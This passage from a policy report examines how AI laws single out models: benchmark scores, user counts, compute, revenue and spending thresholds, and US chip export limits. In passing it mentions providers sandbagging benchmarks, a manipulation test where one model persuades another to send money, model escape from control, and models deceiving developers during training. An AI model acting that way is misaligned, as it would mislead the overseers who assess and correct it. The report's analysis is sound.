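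All of these tests need a finished model, so they can't replace the compute estimate made before training. They are better suited to the next stage, when a provider claims that its model is an exception or the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold.

### How saturation limits the score

A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90, and no model can score higher, however capable it is.

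Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models well before that point. In the example, o3-mini already scored 95 per cent on MATH-level-5 and 97 per cent on HumanEval. Perfect results on both would have raised its combined score by only 0.17, so nearly all further gains had to come from the other two benchmarks. Once scores on those also approach the maximum, a model that is much better than its predecessor gets almost the same combined score.

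This does little harm while the threshold stays at 0.99, because the strongest models all score far above it. But the Act's definition is relative, so the threshold has to rise as models improve. If it rose to 4.60, mistakes in the benchmarks could determine how a model is classified. With 3 per cent of the official answers wrong in each benchmark, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 4.60.

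Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its maximum. They rightly let the regulator assume a lower maximum when a benchmark contains errors. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly or very highly saturated, and note that a benchmark can saturate below its nominal maximum.

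Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator review the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months to keep them current, possibly with the help of an expert group. New benchmarks also require new weights and a new constant, so a score of 2 on one basket is not equivalent to a score of 2 on the next, and the regulator would have to retest older models to compare them with new ones. Two revisions a year would also require the Commission to move much faster than it has with its single compute figure, which it has not yet updated.

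### Deliberate underperformance

A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to score badly. It could train its model to do worse on the benchmarks, or test it in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a low score would damage the provider's reputation, because customers look at the same benchmarks. They would also forbid training on the test questions, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose providers that do. They argue that detailed instructions would leave little room for poor testing on the question-and-answer benchmarks, but concede that agent tests are easier to manipulate. Under their proposal, if the regulator got a much better result using the provider's stated method, the regulator's result would count.

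Retesting by the regulator is the strongest of these safeguards because it doesn't depend on the provider's motives. Reputation is weaker because a company could show customers a strong version of its model and the regulator a weak one. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's team used different models for different benchmarks, though in that case to improve Llama 4's results.

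The tiers make it easier to underperform deliberately. In the full calculation, DeepSeek-V3's developer would have to lower its MMLU-Pro score by about 32 percentage points to bring the model below the GPT-4o threshold through that benchmark alone. Under the tiered procedure, a drop of 12 points would end the testing at the first step. The regulator could reduce this problem by spot-checking models whose testing ends at an early tier.

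Poor testing can have the same effect by accident. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored −2.66, near the bottom of the table, because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The same table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73 per cent on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table as a proof of concept with known failures. A regulator would need much more careful testing, especially because faulty scores also affect the weights.

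### From capability to dangerous behaviour

Hobbhahn and colleagues claim only that their method identifies advanced models, and explicitly leave open whether it is suitable for classifying models as having systemic risk. This limit matters because a model's score on mathematics and programming does not show whether it would help an attacker.

Vanschoren, who also worked on the capability proposal, starts his own study from this gap. A model below the frontier may still make cyberattacks easier, and general benchmarks would not reveal this. He therefore proposes that the classification take into account both a model's capability and any harmful tendencies found with safety benchmarks. These benchmarks cover, for example, help with chemical or biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and manipulation. In one manipulation test, an AI model tries to persuade another to transfer money.

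Because such tests are expensive, Vanschoren suggests first giving every model a cheap capability test and quick checks for manipulation and loss of human control. Models that exceed a capability threshold, or that are intended for sensitive areas such as medicine, would then go through the more thorough safety tests. Using capability as a filter in this way is sensible, but the threshold must be well below the level of the most advanced models. Otherwise, a less advanced model that could help with a biological weapon would skip the thorough tests, even though the proposal is meant to catch such models.

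Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are much less mature than capability benchmarks. Many cover only a narrow aspect of safety, and fixed questions can miss harms that nobody foresaw. A good safety score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though clear evidence of dangerous behaviour is a strong reason to look more closely. Vanschoren wants experts to probe models for weaknesses as well (red-teaming).

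### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Both proposals depend on the construct validity of benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78 per cent of the benchmark articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without an uncertainty estimate, a regulator can't tell whether a gap like the one between Mistral Large and GPT-4o is real. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because reviewers who assessed the same articles agreed only moderately.

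Bean and colleagues describe some problems that are easy to overlook. For example, if the questions come from an exam that students take without a calculator, the examiners will have chosen convenient numbers. A model's score is then little evidence of how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggle with. A benchmark that requires answers in a strict format partly measures the ability to follow that format.

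Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such problems in the scores themselves. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared the resulting model rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis because of saturation or formatting problems.

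Safety benchmarks often failed this test. Correlations between benchmarks of the same concept were frequently close to zero or negative for bias, refusing harmful requests and recognising unsafe content. If a regulator used one of these benchmarks to classify models, its choice could determine which models were classified as having systemic risk. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove the benchmarks are bad, since a concept like bias may cover several distinct things. In that case, a regulator should specify the behaviour it is worried about rather than rely on a general score for bias or safety.

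Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. The labels are therefore a poor guide to which ability a benchmark measures. This makes it hard to tell whether a model is good at reasoning specifically, but it supports using a combined score for general capability.

A benchmark can also measure a different concept from the one it is described as measuring. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as which of two people, a man and a woman, is strong, when the only information given is that they go to the gym together. The correct answer is that it can't be determined. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Even so, BBQ is often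 the only bias benchmark for which companies report results on new commercial models.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had already raised a broader version of this concern. The study used principal component analysis to give 26 chat models a general capability score, then measured how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with it. Many correlated closely. The correlations were 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, which researchers used to assess how well models match human preferences, compared with an average of 0.68 between pairs of capability benchmarks. The paper uses the word "safetywashing" for presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

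Using such a safety benchmark to classify models could be counterproductive. If scores rise with capability, a rule that flags low-scoring models will mostly flag weak models and miss the most capable ones. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. Those figures would help a regulator avoid the worst benchmarks, though they note that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

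### Counting users

User numbers don't depend on what a benchmark measures, and companies mostly track them already. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which excludes someone who only reads an article that a chatbot wrote.

Röttger and colleagues are concerned with harm from ordinary use. A slight political slant matters little in a single conversation, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. Stereotypes and misinformation can spread in the same way, even through models that aren't advanced. They think such harms are almost certainly occurring already but are unlikely to be catastrophic. They leave out models used in critical settings such as hospitals, infrastructure and finance. A model that helps run a power grid may have only a handful of direct users, but its failure could affect millions of people, and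 a user count would miss that risk.

Under the proposal, every company that makes a model available to more than a few thousand people would report its monthly users to the regulator. The count would include only people who send more than a set number of requests, to exclude those who try a model once. The regulator would add up the figures for each model across all the companies that offer it. A total above a second threshold, probably in the millions, would then be a reason to classify the model.

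Röttger and colleagues reject downloads and search traffic as substitutes because they measure popularity rather than use. Surveys don't work well either, since people may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model they are using.

The Act already contains a cruder measure. When the Commission considers designating a model, it presumes a high impact on the EU market if the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users. But a business user can be a two-person consultancy or the owner of an app with 20 million users. Röttger and colleagues point out a similar problem with counting the customers who connect their own software to a model, and solve it by having the companies that run the apps report their users too.

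A reach threshold would also bring in models for which some of the systemic-risk duties make little sense. Securing a model against theft does nothing about political bias, and is less useful if the model is old and others are just as capable. Röttger and colleagues examined a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how providers can meet these duties, and found that it prioritized risks from advanced capabilities. They consider most of the duties general enough to cover bias too. Still, a reach threshold would be easier to justify if it triggered tests for bias and misinformation, and left the strictest security requirements to models that would be dangerous if stolen.

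## Training cost and company revenue in American AI laws

American lawmakers also started with training compute, but the measures they have added are in dollars. The first was the cost of training the model, and later laws use the revenue of the company that trained it. The table gives the thresholds in a presidential order, a vetoed bill and three state laws.

| Law | Training compute (operations) | Training cost | Company's yearly revenue |
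|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | above 10<sup>26</sup>, or above 10<sup>23</sup> for biological-sequence models | none | none |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | above 10<sup>26</sup> | above $100 million | none |
| California SB 53 (2025) | above 10<sup>26</sup> | none | above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | above 10<sup>26</sup> | none | above $500 million |
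| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | above 10<sup>26</sup> | none | above $500 million |

The three state laws impose some duties on every developer above the compute threshold. The heavier duties apply only to developers that also have revenue above $500 million.

### From compute to training cost

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Zach Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. That threshold is ten times the EU's. For models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, according to Longterm Wiki's *US Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Biden also ordered a study of how models trained on biological data could increase biosecurity risks (Federal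 Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, added training cost as a second condition. It would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than 100 million dollars. The developer would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than 500 million dollars in damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legislators added the cost condition because critics expected cheaper computation to bring many ordinary models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

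The bill calculated cost at the average market price of cloud computing, so a developer could not avoid the bill by owning its chips or negotiating a discount. In 2024 the two conditions nearly coincided. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost 70 to 100 million dollars.

The cost and compute thresholds would have drifted apart as prices fell, because a fixed cost threshold allows more computation as computation gets cheaper. Suppose that 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost exactly 100 million dollars and the market price then halves. The same run now costs 50 million dollars and is exempt, and a developer has to use 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations before the law applies.

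A cost threshold keeps the number of regulated companies small, but a lower training cost does not make a model safer. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold after 2027 but not its monetary one. Lowering the compute threshold would have had no effect on models that cost less than 100 million dollars, because the bill covered only models above both thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost about 5.6 million dollars at the rental price its developer assumed, was far below both.

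### Newsom's veto and the reply

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that the debate was about whether to regulate models by their cost and number of computations or to evaluate "the system's actual risks". He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

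The next month, Transformer published a reply, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. A regulator can find out a model's actual risks only by testing it, and someone has to decide which models to test. Testing every new model for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks would cost start-ups more than they can afford, and most of the effort would go into models that foreseeably have no such abilities. Like Heim and Koessler, this article and the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommend using compute only as a filter.

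This answers the complaint about false alarms well, but SB 1047 did somewhat more than filter models. The bill required developers to have a safety plan and take reasonable care before any test had shown a danger, though it did not ban large models.

The reply is much weaker on missed cases, because no one tests a small, specialised model that never reaches the threshold. Executive Order 14110 had addressed one such group with a lower threshold for biological models, but SB 1047 had no equivalent. Newsom's argument therefore supports adding lower thresholds for particular kinds of model, but gives little reason to drop compute. He named no replacement measure, and pointed instead to federal guidance and state risk analyses still under way.

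Newsom's point about high-risk settings concerns different harms. Transformer's article accepts that compute thresholds do little about racial bias or non-consensual sexual images, which need other rules. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, and California could have both kinds of law. In a response published by his office, Senator Wiener said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

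### Revenue thresholds in California, New York and Illinois

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which still selects models by compute but adds a revenue threshold. Amendments that July set the threshold at 100 million dollars a year "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators then raised it to 500 million dollars to address opponents' concerns, and dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030. Both changes concerned who should bear the regulatory burden, and neither depended on evidence about which models are dangerous.

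New York's RAISE Act included compute costs above 100 million dollars in its definition of a frontier model when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment then replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from 10 million dollars to 1 million. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no cost threshold and exempts universities in the state when they do academic research.

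Illinois adopted the same thresholds in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, required from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the findings.

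The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* divides the duties as follows:

- **Every developer above the compute threshold** must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.
- **Developers that also exceed the revenue threshold** must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments, report on the risks of using models internally, and pay for the audit.

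Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. A large developer must describe in its framework the capability thresholds it uses to recognise such a risk, but it chooses those thresholds.

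For large developers, compute serves as an initial filter and capability tests follow, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended. But a developer below the revenue threshold can train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have no duty under the act to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe. In New York, the basic duties are also weaker for such a developer, because the civil penalties for failing to report an incident or for misleading the public apply only to large developers.

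The shared thresholds may not stay aligned. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, and the state's technology department now only makes yearly recommendations. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission, by contrast, can amend its threshold, and warns that the legal definitions could diverge further. It wants Congress to direct a federal body to write a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks.

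### Which models are dangerous and which companies can pay

The state laws use thresholds to identify both which models could cause great harm and which companies can afford to comply.

For a time, training compute seemed to identify both the most dangerous models and the companies with the most money. Larger training runs had been the main source of new capabilities for several years, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), and only rich companies could pay for the largest ones, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes. Better methods and cheaper computation weaken the link between a model's danger and its developer's wealth.

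Revenue is relevant only to the question about cost, and it is not a very accurate measure. The state laws count gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of *affiliates*, which are companies under common control. This includes revenue unrelated to AI, such as a supermarket chain's grocery sales, but not the money a start-up raises from investors. Suppose a company is founded in January 2027, raises 3 billion dollars and trains one of the world's most capable models that year. If it sells less than 500 million dollars of services that year and has no affiliates with revenue, it will not count as a large developer until 2029 at the earliest.

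Four hypothetical developers illustrate how the rules differ. Alder is a leading AI company, and Birch is a retailer that trained a modest model for customer service. Cedar and Dogwood are start-ups that rely on investors' money. Of these two, only Cedar has a model that could help someone carry out a catastrophic cyberattack.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Training compute | Dangerous model? | Compute above 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million | Both required |
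|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $10 billion | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | yes | covered | covered | covered |
| Birch | $2 billion | 10<sup>24</sup> | no | not covered | covered | not covered |
| Cedar | $20 million | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | yes | covered | not covered | not covered |
| Dogwood | $20 million | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | no | covered | not covered | not covered |

The compute rule covers both dangerous models but also gives a false alarm for Dogwood. The revenue rule misses Cedar and needlessly covers Birch. A rule that requires both conditions gives no false alarms but still misses Cedar, and it can never cover a model that the compute rule alone would miss. If Cedar had used only 10<sup>25</sup> operations, perhaps by training its model on a larger one's outputs, all three rules would have missed it.

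Cedar and Dogwood have the same revenue and the same compute, so any rule based only on these two numbers would treat them the same. Someone has to test the models to distinguish them. Under the Illinois act, both companies would have only the basic duties, and Cedar might never learn what its model can do.

Cedar's low revenue is also a poor reason to excuse it from testing. At Clark's 2024 estimate, its training run would have cost 140 to 200 million dollars, so its investors can probably pay for tests too. The revenue threshold makes more sense for companies that reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations cheaply, as small firms may do if prices fall far enough. The acts also count the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model, so they could be read as covering a small firm that fine-tunes a large model it downloaded.

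If a company cannot afford to comply, lawmakers could have the regulator run the tests itself or reduce the paperwork, instead of exempting the company. They would then base the testing requirement on how dangerous the model is, and consider the company's finances only when deciding who pays.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, would make the company the trigger for regulation. Their reason differs from the one behind the revenue thresholds. They think much of the danger comes from how a company operates, and that a rule about individual models won't cover it.

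For example, a company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A hundred small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below the compute threshold. Or a company might own one model that is very capable of acting on its own and a weaker one that knows about biological weapons, and the two might pose a serious risk only when they work together.

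They also warn that states could define training compute differently, for instance by counting or excluding learning that continues after release. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, although it could outperform many larger models at mathematics and programming. If dangerous behaviour triggered legal requirements instead, developers would have a reason not to look for it.

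Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions. Banks' products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation starts from the individual product, which changes much less once it is on the market. A rule for companies also avoids the need to define a "new" model. The company could report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found, whether they came from a new model or from a change to an old one.

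Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than a billion dollars on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This is a better threshold than revenue for identifying frontier developers. It doesn't count Birch's retail sales, and it would cover Cedar before Cedar had any revenue, if Cedar was spending that much of its investors' money. They would also accept, as a step towards their own proposal, a law that selects companies by the models they have trained and then regulates the whole company. The state laws partly do this, since they require large developers' frameworks to cover internal governance and security.

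The obvious way to evade such a rule is to divide spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law can already treat related companies as one, and that any such attempt would be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers. Their reply is convincing for companies under common ownership, whose revenue the state laws already add together.

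A more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities spread to companies that spend much less. If the cost of reproducing a capability fell as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed does, a capability that cost $1 billion would cost $125 million two years later. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their rule would then be inadequate on its own, and that they don't have a very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, because new kinds of risk, such as models that deceive their developers during training, would probably appear at those companies first.

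How much this matters depends on the harm a lawmaker wants to prevent. A spending threshold works well for poor security, sabotage and the risky internal use of advanced models, which are problems of large developers. It does little about a start-up whose single model could help an attacker. A law could instead cover any company that exceeds either the spending threshold or the compute threshold. Of the four invented developers, this law would cover Alder, Cedar and Dogwood, and only Dogwood would be a false alarm. If the first duty were only to test the model, Dogwood could show that its model was harmless and be excused from the other duties.

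## Chip performance limits in American export controls

The United States also regulates AI before anyone trains a model, by limiting which chips companies may sell to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, set the first limits on AI chips in October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau says it aims to keep advanced computing out of China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, intelligence analysis and surveillance.

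A company needs a licence to export a chip that reaches the limits, and under the 2022 rule the bureau presumed it would refuse most applications. The limits therefore worked almost as a ban, so errors were serious. An error could lose American companies the sale of a harmless chip or give China's military a useful one.

### Processing speed and interconnect bandwidth

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it reached two limits at once:

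- **Interconnect bandwidth**, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with chips other than its memory, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second.
- **Processing speed**, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800.

Training depends on both a chip's computing speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, because the work is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The rule scores computing speed by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works with. AI chips can typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives both the same score. In the rule's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits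 or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, only just reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second. Reducing either figure was enough to escape the rule, so Nvidia cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second, left the processing speed unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made the same change to its next chip, the H100, and called that version the H800.

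DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication. Working around the chips' slower links took some effort and computing power, but DeepSeek still trained one of the best models available at the end of 2024.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the bureau dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, as the National Law Review (2023) reported. It kept the limit of 4,800 on processing speed, and Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that it replaced the old score with one called *total processing performance*:

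Total processing performance = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

For the H100 and the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China after this rule, the calculation at 16 bits is:

- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the score doesn't count these.

Companies can get around a limit on each chip's score by combining weaker chips. Three chips that score 2,000 each have more processing power together than one that scores 4,800. The bureau therefore added *performance density*, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes this as a way to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip with many small ones. Chips with a low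 density need more silicon for the same performance, so combining them is expensive.

The main category covers chips that score at least 4,800, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. Export Compliance Daily gives the limits for a second category, which covers chips below those levels:

- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a score of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

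The bureau said it issued the new rule because chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The new rule covered the A800 and the H800, since both score above 4,800.

The H20 falls within the range that the rules still allowed. Its score of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and its density, on an area of about 814 square millimetres, is 2.9, just under 3.2. Nvidia could also give it the H100's full link speed, because the bureau had removed its limit on link speed, and faster memory than the H100's, because the bureau had not limited the chip's memory. The table uses rounded specifications for the server versions of the chips.

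| Chip | Total processing performance | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance and 119 per cent of its memory bandwidth.

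### Why memory bandwidth matters for running models

*Memory bandwidth* is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. In training, a chip applies each parameter it reads to many tokens at once, so its processing speed usually limits how fast training runs. When a model answers a user, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters again for each token.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, and serves a single user. Reading the 70 gigabytes for each token takes an H100 at least 21 milliseconds and an H20 at least 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes the H100 about 0.07 milliseconds and the H20 about 0.5. At best, the H20 produces about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48, even though the H100 calculates more than six times as fast.

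The H20 loses this lead when it serves many users at once. The chip reads the parameters once for the whole group, but the arithmetic grows with every user, and in this example the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. The H100 is also much faster at processing a long prompt, because the model can work on all of the prompt's tokens at once. Total processing performance is therefore still partly informative about running models, but it would rank these two chips in the wrong order for some of the work.

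This error became more important when models began to reason at length. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. For each new token, the chip also has to read stored results from the earlier ones, and because these results belong to one conversation, it can't share the reads among users. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, almost a year after the bureau wrote its second rule. Developers train such models by having them generate and score many attempts at a problem, so memory bandwidth now affects part of training as well.

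### How the bureau responded to the H20

In December 2024 the bureau began to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* lists delaying China's development of advanced AI as one of the aims. The new control covered only memory sold as a separate component, so Nvidia could still export the H20 with the memory built in.

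The government closed that gap in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government reversed course that summer and agreed to license the H20. On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra (2026).

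The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau now reviews license applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip must be below both limits to qualify, whereas in 2022 being below either the performance or the bandwidth limit was enough to avoid control, as the A800 and H800 did.

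The 2026 limits closely follow the specifications of existing products. The MI325X scores about 20,900 and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, just below both limits. The H200 combines the H100's processing performance with faster memory, and scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The 2022 controls had a different aim, and measuring the chips cannot settle which aim is right.

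Several of the conditions make it harder to design a chip around the limits:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule.
- Exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to American customers, counted in total processing performance. A chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The 2022 rule relied on the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.
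- Memory bandwidth includes all memory the chip can reach, wherever it is, unless the exporter has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth.

The exporter must also show that the sales won't delay American orders, that the buyer is not a military user, and that the buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely. Chinese companies may have influenced these terms. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) describes testimony that Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and relayed their position to officials, though it isn't clear whether the department accepted any changes.

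The government soon used the same performance thresholds to define which chips are subject to a new import tariff, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips bound for China have to pass through the United States for testing, so the tariff lets the government collect its 25 per cent.

### H200 sales in 2026

The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (Outlook India, 2026) attributes these figures to a congressional committee. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025 as a company linked to China's military.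 A performance limit applies to a chip regardless of who buys it, so the licence review has to identify buyers with military links.

Far fewer chips reached mainland China. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wanted to avoid greater reliance on American technology, was withholding approval for large-scale imports. The figure comes from two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import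 approval* (2026).

On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped sending China licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips there in the previous quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that this figure is not for the H200 alone, and that Nvidia hasn't explained the halt or said whether it is permanent. *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, from the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, quotes Kress as telling CNBC that Nvidia no longer ships the H200 anywhere. If that is accurate, the halt may have little to do with export policy.

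### Renting chips abroad

A limit on the chips a company may buy does not restrict the chips it can rent. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies appeared free to rent advanced chips in other countries, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve them.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million in combined total processing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together and that the limit can also apply to chips already installed. Korea JoongAng Daily's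 *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has cancelled a $150 million contract to lease newer Nvidia chips.

The new limit equals the processing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But 750 H200s have 43 per cent more memory bandwidth than 750 H100s, so they can serve more users in work that depends on memory. The bureau added a memory limit in January, but the new limit is again based only on processing power.

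### Whether the limits worked

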